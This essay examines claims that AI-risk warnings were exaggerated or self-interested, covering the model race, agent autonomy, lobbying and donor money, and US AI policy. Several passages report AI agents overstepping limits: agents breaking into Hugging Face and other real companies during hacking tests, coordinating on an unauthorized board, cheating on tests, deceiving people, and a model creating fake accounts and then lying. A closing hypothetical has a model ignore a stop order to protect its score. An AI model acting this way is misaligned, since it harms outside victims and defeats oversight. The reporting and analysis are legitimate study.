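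Bad evidence for a danger gives no reason to believe the danger is absent. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, the owner should replace it, but the false alarms don't show that the house can't burn down.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case against alarm in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that its effects would take decades. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies still have to turn it into reliable products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies rightly demand proof that a system works. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work telling AI what to do and supervising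 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports Sacks's view of a division of labor between people and AI much better than his post did. It also supports his distrust of handing control of AI to a few institutions. But they presented their view as a way of understanding AI over decades, not as a claim confirmed by one summer's model releases. They wanted governments to collect more evidence about risks and to make society more resilient to attacks.

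Slow adoption is also a better argument against warnings of job losses than against warnings of misuse. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, even though a hospital may need ten years to change its procedures.

### The race in late 2026

Sacks was right that the leading companies were in close competition, and they stayed close for longer than he had been willing to promise. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Over the ten months after GPT-5's release, the highest score passed from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by less than one point over OpenAI's best model, well within the margin of error in Epoch AI's table.

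The same thing happened in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within about a week. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranks these two models at the top of its index. OpenAI set six of the eight records from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so the lead changed hands less evenly than "leapfrogging" suggests, but no company pulled far ahead.

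The models' best score rose by 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5 came out, more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from June 2024. Epoch AI also found that the rate of progress almost doubled in April 2024. No single system left the others behind, so this is not the takeoff that Sacks rejected. But it shows that rivals can stay level while all of them accelerate, which makes the gap between companies a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

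His figures for open models are harder to check because he didn't say how he measured capability. A model that answers 85% as many test questions as the best model may have missed all the hard ones, and whether that matters depends on the job. He was right that customers pay a large premium for the best model. On Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page, Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per word as the median comparable model, and scores 65 against a median of 40. The median model therefore gets about 60% of the top score at a quarter of the price, but this comparison doesn't isolate open models, so it can't confirm or refute his 80–90% figure.

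### How much direction agents need

Sacks's claim that models "must be heavily prompted" held up worst, because that limitation was already shrinking when he wrote about it. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of task AI could complete on its own was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would roughly quadruple by autumn 2026.

In 2026 agents worked for long periods without help. Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents covers runs in which a model worked for about 10 to 34 hours without human intervention. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes each.

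The other half of the claim, that people must verify the output, held up much better. Hong tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, including the two best, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of 50 professional tax assignments, the best model passed only 10.8% of its attempts.

Sacks had treated prompting and checking as one process, in which a person looks at each result before asking for the next. With a long-running agent, the check may come a day later. That delay is fine for a tax return, which does no harm until someone files it, but the check comes too late if the agent has already done something harmful to a stranger's computer.

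### Agents that broke into outside systems

This happened several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents had shared information on an unauthorized message board, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to cheat on the test. "No one had instructed them to do this," according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

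Anthropic found four incidents of its own, also during hacking tests, in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The models had been told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

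These incidents are consistent with a narrow reading of Sacks's claim that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the task it gave them, or had tried to hide what they did. METR (2026) had reached a similar view in June about agents in general. It found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

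In a broader sense, the claim was already doubtful in 2025. Even Summerfield and colleagues, who were skeptical about scheming, wrote that agents can form goals that nobody gave them, because they choose their own intermediate steps. An agent asked to fix a program, for example, may decide to download other software first. Most such steps are harmless, but an agent trying to get a high test score can also choose to break into a company.

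The Hugging Face attack also complicates Srinivasan's argument about a balance of power. He expected AI systems to check one another because they would serve different people. In the attack, hundreds of agents from one company worked together in a way the company had not authorized. This doesn't refute him, because the agents didn't belong to rivals, but it shows that having many AI systems is not in itself a safeguard.

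Sacks could fairly reply that all this happened in tests of hacking ability, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic itself thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues also tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instance (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

His statement of April 2026 that nobody had seen such behavior "in the wild" is harder to defend now. None of the incidents involved blackmail, but they had real victims. The UK AI Security Institute also reported "sustained, unsanctioned activity" aimed at real people during its tests, according to Semafor. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model created fake accounts to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code, then lied about it. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recounts a story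 about an agent in Australia that hacked a gym's booking system and removed another customer to get its user into a class, though this is a media anecdote of the kind Summerfield and colleagues warned against.

Their advice influenced how investigators studied the larger incidents, or at least the investigators arrived at similar methods. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to attack real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. For the September assessment, its researchers restarted runs from the middle after changing the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5 usually kept attacking when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

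Anthropic then built an imitation of the original test and ran it on several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the lower rate may not hold on the real internet.

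## The claim that the warnings were funded and self-interested

Sacks believed the warnings about AI were wrong and said so many people kept making them because they had something to gain. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening people to win rules that would hurt its competitors. In November he claimed that a few rich donors had paid for the public's fear of AI. He has also said former Biden officials were among the people behind the alarm. Each accusation needs its own evidence, since a company can lobby for its own benefit whether or not anyone is funding propaganda.

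### How companies capture regulation

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this usually happens to regulation, because an industry with millions of dollars at stake will lobby much harder than members of the public who each lose a few cents.

A rule can protect large companies simply by being expensive to follow. If every AI company had to spend $10 million a year on safety tests and paperwork, a company with $7 billion in annual revenue would spend about 0.14% of its revenue, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. The large company might therefore welcome the rule.

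Andreessen made this argument about AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more of their illegal alcohol. Andreessen thought the campaign for AI regulation included both sincere believers and chief executives who wanted protection from competition.

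Vance raised the same suspicion in Paris. According to Roll Call's transcript, he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is good advice, and Altman's request to the Senate in May 2023 was a reason to give it. OpenAI led the market when he asked for a new agency to license the most capable AI models, and a licensing agency can keep new companies out.

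But Vance did not name a company or a rule, and by then not all large AI companies were asking for more regulation. A month after his speech, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

Sacks did name a company when Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, published a talk he had given in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

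Clark called himself an optimist about the technology who was also "deeply afraid", partly because of an AI system that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. Trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game, the system drove in circles, hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark thought current models had the same basic problem. He urged the public to force AI companies to share what they knew about job losses, mental health and misaligned systems.

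Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

A suspicious reader can find some support for this claim in Clark's essay. He wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready when one happens. That is a political strategy, but he described it openly, and the disclosure requirements he wanted would have applied to his own company.

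Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) gave examples: Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, had praised the AI Action Plan, and supported Trump's efforts to expand the energy supply. Anthropic had opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but so had the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

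A few days before Amodei's statement, Sacks had disputed a Bloomberg report that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic. He denied targeting the company and complained that it had deliberately presented itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys".

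### Whether Anthropic stood to gain

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is hard to believe. Many state AI bills in 2025 dealt with deepfakes or discrimination, and legislators did not need an AI company to interest them in those subjects.

SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, is a better test of the self-interest claim. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models. Amodei pointed out that this requirement exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

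Anthropic asked the legislature to exempt small rivals from SB 53, which is a good answer to the charge that it wanted to crush startups. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill. If SB 53 protected big companies in general, Google and OpenAI should have wanted it too.

But a company can also use regulation against rivals its own size. Anthropic had published a safety protocol since 2023, so SB 53 required little new work from it, while a competitor that had spent less on safety would have more to do. A reputation for safety is also worth more when customers are worried. Amodei's reply doesn't address this version of the charge. The advantage is still modest, because writing and publishing a protocol costs very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

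Critics on the left share the worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He and Sacks could agree that AI companies should not write their own rules while disagreeing about whether AI should be regulated at all.

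### Where the billion dollars came from

In November 2025 Sacks shifted his criticism from companies to donors. In an X post attacking the "Doomer Industrial Complex", he argued that Americans' distrust of AI had not arisen naturally and blamed "propaganda money". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture researcher whom Sacks cited.

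Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk from AI. She attributes much of their money to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum cryptocurrency network; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud. Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy (later renamed Coefficient Giving), was by far the largest funder.

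She explained how she reached her figure of "over $1 Billion" in a post on X, saved on a page of links called *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries had put the funding at $500 million and $883 million, but neither included $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

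One organization therefore accounts for more than half of the lower total and over 40% of the higher one. Most of its money came from a single cryptocurrency gift from Buterin in 2021. A nonprofit can keep such a gift for decades, so the amount it received doesn't show how much anyone spent on publicity.

Weiss-Blatt's figure also covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, which Sacks treated as propaganda. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Some of its grants pay for technical work on making models behave as their developers intend. A researcher who looks for flaws in a model may eventually influence public opinion, just as a cancer researcher may by finding that a chemical is dangerous.

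Other grants were closer to what Sacks had in mind. Open Philanthropy was the first to fund Horizon, a fellowship that places AI policy staff in congressional offices. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog wrote that most concrete progress comes from "people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes" and that public argument is a small part of the work. This account counts against the idea of a giant publicity campaign, but it wouldn't reassure anyone worried about quiet influence in Washington.

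A billion dollars also looks smaller next to other spending. Coefficient Giving puts philanthropic funding for climate work at $9–15 billion in 2023. It has a reason to emphasize how little money AI safety receives, but the AI industry itself spends much more. Clark estimated that the leading companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on infrastructure for training AI in 2025.

The estimates have since grown. Moynihan, writing in the New York Post, cited a report in which the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claims that a network centered on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds work on malaria and farm animal welfare, so the total may include grants unrelated to AI.

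### Whether the money changed public opinion

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the spending had worked. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and he attributed the difference to the donors.

The same survey gives reasons to doubt this. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*, which reports the results, puts optimism about AI at 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, although the groups Weiss-Blatt mapped concentrate on Washington, California and London. American optimism had also risen by four percentage points since 2022, so if donors were funding pessimism during those years, it had little apparent effect. They might have prevented a larger rise, but to show this Sacks would need a comparison that isolates their influence from everything else that differs between America and China, including censorship.

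Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If he is right, the donors have had trouble even getting the public to share their main concern. Adelstein is sympathetic to the movement, but anyone can check his claim by asking people what they fear.

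### The donors' stake in AI companies

Sacks could have made a stronger case about conflicts of interest by citing the donors' investments. Three of the four people Weiss-Blatt named had invested in Anthropic, the company Sacks accused of profiting from fear. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part in that round, and Bankman-Fried led the next one.

By September 2026, according to The Next Web, money for AI safety was increasingly coming from the wealth of the companies that advocates are supposed to watch. It may be given as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate grants, but it comes from "the same handful of companies".

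This is a serious conflict of interest, although it doesn't clearly lead people to exaggerate the danger. A charity that depends on Anthropic shares has a reason to want Anthropic to grow, so it might criticize the company less, support rules that suit the company, or avoid calling for a halt to frontier AI. The bias could make the published warnings too mild.

### Former Biden officials

The accusation of partisanship also has some truth. Several people who worked on AI for Biden joined or advised Anthropic after leaving government, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Nolan reports that Amodei once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". According to Moynihan, the Bull Moose Project found that 99.8% of the candidates who received money from the network were Democrats.

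Krishnan said the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence. He called it an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused it of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

Amodei replied that Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired both Republicans and Democrats, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. The donations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Moskovitz had been giving large sums to defeat Trump since 2016, years before AI safety became an election issue. His choice of candidates mostly shows that he is a Democrat.

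The accusation also does not easily explain why some Republicans shared the concern. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit it to federal testing, including tests for loss of control. A month later, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.

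The Future of Life Institute organized that statement, so Sacks could still say that the donors had reached Bannon. On the November podcast he had already said that some Republicans were falling for the campaign. But this makes his theory difficult to test, because he can treat a Democrat's warning about AI as evidence for it and say that a Republican who gives the same warning has been fooled.

The Senate's vote on state AI laws is poor evidence for either side, because senators had many reasons to keep those laws, such as protecting children and preserving their states' powers.

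### What a motive can tell us

The officials argue, roughly, that people who warn about AI gain from regulation, that people who stand to gain are unreliable, and that the public can therefore discount their warnings. Even if the first two claims are true, it matters how much the public discounts the warnings.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the bridge ahead is unsafe, and a ferry owner tells her that it is. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often someone like him would give that warning if the bridge were unsafe, compared with how often he would give it if the bridge were safe.

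| Who gives the warning | Would warn if the bridge were unsafe | Would warn if it were sound | Her new estimate that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passerby with nothing to gain | 90% of the time | 9% | About 53% |
| A ferry owner who exaggerates | 90% | 45% | About 18% |
| A ferry owner who warns almost everyone | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Even in the last row, where the warning is worthless, her estimate only returns to its original 10%. Finding out that the ferry owner makes money from frightened drivers gives her no reason to think the bridge is safer than she thought before she met him, and she would have to inspect the bridge to learn whether it is.

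A claimant's self-interest is a reason to check the claim more carefully. If a ferry owner who would profit from a bridge's closure produces a photograph of a crack in the bridge, it is reasonable to ask when the photograph was taken and whether it shows the right bridge. If an inspector then finds the crack, the owner's profits no longer matter much. Anthropic's blackmail study deserved the same scrutiny and received it when British researchers examined its methods.

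*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a report from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, argues that incentives encourage exaggerated fear of AI. It adds, however, that calling the reaction a panic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless".

A warning can also be profitable and true. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, began to support international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, and its earlier opposition to limits had also been in its interest. Anyone who judged the danger from DuPont's motives would have had to change their mind when the company changed its strategy, although the chemistry of the atmosphere stayed the same.

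### People with less to gain

The officials' accusation is hardest to apply to people who don't profit from regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to think AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the next ten years (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He could be badly wrong about the risk, but he has no obvious way to profit from SB 53.

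Bengio is a less clear case because in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, with support from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. But he was already warning about AI before then, and a famous professor has easier ways to raise money than telling governments that research in his field might lead to deaths.

Advocates and Anthropic also disagree too much to be one organization. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that it stop racing to build more powerful AI. The ban on superintelligence that Bannon endorsed the next month would have applied to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

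Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute that organized the call for that ban. If the donors had been spreading fear to enrich Anthropic, they would have had good reason not to ask for a ban. The signatories also didn't all belong to one party, since they included Bannon as well as Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Biden.

### The money against regulation

People who dismiss the risk have interests too. In his essay, Clark accused unnamed people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. Sacks made the reverse accusation, and both have the same weakness, because spending money to promote a view doesn't make it wrong.

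Opponents of strict AI regulation had plenty of money. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group on that side, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Obsolete reported that two journalists had connected an allied organization, Build American AI, to a pair of anonymous X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", posted violent rhetoric.

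Anthropic also joined the contest, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

Sacks had financial interests of his own, as he remained a partner at Craft Ventures while he ran AI policy. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances without a waiver stating that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI later that year. According to the first waiver, though, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto-related holdings, of which at least $85 million was his.

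In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The newspaper called his position one of the "most advantageous moonlighting roles in the federal government", in a passage quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington*. It said that policies he supported could bring companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales.

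Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Gizmodo reports that he accused the newspaper of having an agenda, saying it had asked him about various claims and left them out after he refuted them. Andreessen praised him as a man who had volunteered for public service "for a dollar a day". The number of investments is also a poor guide to their value, and many technology companies now describe themselves as AI companies.

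Sacks's warnings about regulation would be suspect by the standard he applied to Anthropic, because rules that slowed AI could reduce the value of his holdings. It is fairer to treat those holdings as a reason to check his claims carefully. Some of his claims held up when checked, including that the leading models would stay close in capability.

### The slowdown essay and the "hoax"

The argument about motives grew much more intense in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

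On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development, citing both AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the July attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

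Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) and linked it to the coming elections and competition from open models.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have a plausible motive, since both sell access to closed models and could profit from rules restricting the free, open models that take away their customers. But a simpler explanation for the timing is that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company two months earlier, and people in the industry were alarmed. Evidence of orchestration would have to show that somebody had arranged or paid for Coxon's departure, and he presumably gave up a well-paid job by leaving.

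Trump went further on Monday 14 September, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. Basu notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Referring to himself, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

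He also wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of a hoax, because it implies that an AI company could do something dangerous enough for the government to prevent.

Then Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He was mocking their business sense, but his question conflicts with Sacks's accusation eleven months earlier that Anthropic was seeking strict rules in order to get rich. The same rules could not both enrich the company and bankrupt it.

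One could try to reconcile the two. Trump was writing about regulation "if strongly implemented", and a chief executive might demand strict rules in public while expecting mild ones that would hurt only his rivals. A general slowdown could also suit a company already in front. To support this theory, officials would need to show which rules Anthropic asked for in private and how they differed from those it praised in public.

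A company may also want regulation for more ordinary reasons. Amodei may believe what he wrote. A company that fears its own technology still loses customers if it slows down alone, so it has a reason to want a rule that slows everyone. Executives may also prefer a known rule to an unpredictable government. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, some who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

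Trump had support from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose interest was even clearer. Trump telephoned Huang while he was being interviewed on stage that Monday, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and stocks had slipped that morning at the prospect of a slowdown. Huang may be right about the risk, but he has at least as much money at stake as Amodei does.

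### The split inside the White House

Trump's officials were less united than his posts suggested. Twelve days before Trump called the warnings a hoax, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) drew partly on unnamed sources to describe a struggle between Lutnick's Commerce Department and Kratsios's science office. The two offices were competing for influence over AI policy, which is different from disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team."

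Curi also reported that the administration was considering a new AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, said he opposed creating a new regulatory body because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. His worry about regulatory capture would be reasonable here, since the brokerage industry pays for FINRA and AI companies might pay for their own regulator.

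Lutnick had meanwhile reconciled with Anthropic. He said on the same day that the company was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*).

Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails for AI. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarized a report in The Atlantic that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way.

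In early October, Bessent publicly criticized "alarmism" about AI but also said that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Wiles had coordinated the government's AI policy for about eight months but was no longer chief of staff when The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described the gap she had left.

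## The catastrophic risks the government still accepted: the AI Action Plan and the renamed safety institute

Sacks spent the autumn of 2025 accusing others of spreading fear about AI, but in July he had signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, which called for the government to prepare for AI-assisted biological weapons. Kratsios and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, also signed it. Most of the plan concerns matters like building permits, chip factories and training electricians, but the three men also wrote that the government had to stop malicious people from misusing or stealing AI, and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

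### The dangers named in the Action Plan

The AI Action Plan's most direct warning comes near the end, where the White House wrote that frontier models "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" by helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. On the next page, it added that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens".

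In the AI Action Plan, the White House also admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a language model works, but they often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so its behavior is hard to predict. When Clark wrote three months later that AI was a mysterious creature and not a predictable machine, Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Clark's language was more alarming, but Sacks had signed the plan, which made the same observation.

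To address weapons and hacking risks, the plan mainly proposed that CAISI test frontier models together with the companies that build them. Federal agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, would start a program on interpretability (research on how to tell what is happening inside a model), control (how to limit the damage a model can do even if it misbehaves) and robustness (how to make models harder to trick).

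The biosecurity proposals are the strictest, and they call for more government control over synthetic DNA orders than Biden did. Biden's screening policy had largely relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The Trump White House wanted every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also asked for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company could not simply order from another.

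The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the plan's work on testing models for biological risks important. It pointed out that a chatbot mainly increases the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while a model trained on biological data might help someone design a new one that is deadlier or that existing medicines can't treat. Biden's order set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models than for other models. The Action Plan has no equivalent, and it proposes exploring whether to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to provide training data for such models.

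The AI Action Plan uses almost none of the vocabulary of the AI safety debate. "Existential", "catastrophic", "doomer" and "loss of control" do not appear, and "safety" appears only once, in "safety-critical". These counts are better evidence of the words officials were willing to use than of what they believed. An official who thought the dangers imaginary would have avoided the words, but so would one who wanted to get safety research approved by a White House that disliked such language.

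### Security risks and AI safety

Nearly all the dangers in the AI Action Plan come from an enemy who steals a model, uses one to build a weapon, or hides something in the software that Americans buy from abroad. Governments have long experience with security risks like these. Researchers use "AI safety" to cover both such misuse and harm that nobody intended, including loss of control.

The plan's reason for testing American models fits this pattern, since the White House wrote that the risks found in them are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". If CAISI found that a new American model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the finding would serve as a warning about what China or a terrorist group might have a year later. The plan has no step at which the finding would affect the American model's release.

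Officials also looked for hidden misbehavior mainly in foreign systems. The White House asked CAISI to check adversaries' AI for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". (A backdoor is a secret flaw that lets whoever planted it take over later.) The White House made no similar request about American models, although Anthropic had published its blackmail results, most of them from American models, a month earlier.

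When the plan does discuss something like loss of control, it treats it as unreliability. The White House argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake", and that better research would let the country use AI more fully. That is true, but it describes the problem as a lost opportunity, when an unpredictable model may also do damage where people already use it.

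Describing the problem this way has some advantages. A senator who would never vote for an "AI safety" program may vote to fund DARPA, and much of the research is the same. If scientists learn to tell from a model's internal workings why it chose a target, they can probably use the same method to find out whether it is deceiving them.

The label matters more when people design tests. A tester who expects only mistakes will run a model many times under varied conditions and count the failures. But if the model might behave well because it has detected the test, a low count doesn't prove much, and the tester needs other methods.

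### A weapon that keeps firing

Military systems have killed the wrong people because they were unreliable. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The system made this error without having any aims of its own, and its operators had seconds to decide whether to trust the identification.

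Suppose a navy trains an AI model by rewarding it for every missile it destroys, then puts it in charge of a ship's defensive guns. During an exercise, the captain orders it to stop, and it keeps firing. Investigators might later find that static garbled the order and the model never received it, or that the model received the order but ignored it because stopping would have lowered its score.

The first failure is unreliability and the second is a small loss of control, but nobody on the ship could tell them apart at the time. A second radio link would fix the first but not the second, where it would only deliver the same order again.

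The Action Plan covers more of this example than its vocabulary suggests. The White House wanted AI in safety-critical uses to have instruments that "detect performance shifts", which would help with ordinary faults, and the research it proposed on control and interpretability could help with disobedience. But the White House didn't ask anyone to test whether a military model obeys an order to stop when stopping conflicts with its goal. An official who used the plan as a checklist could buy the extra radio and conclude that nothing more was needed.

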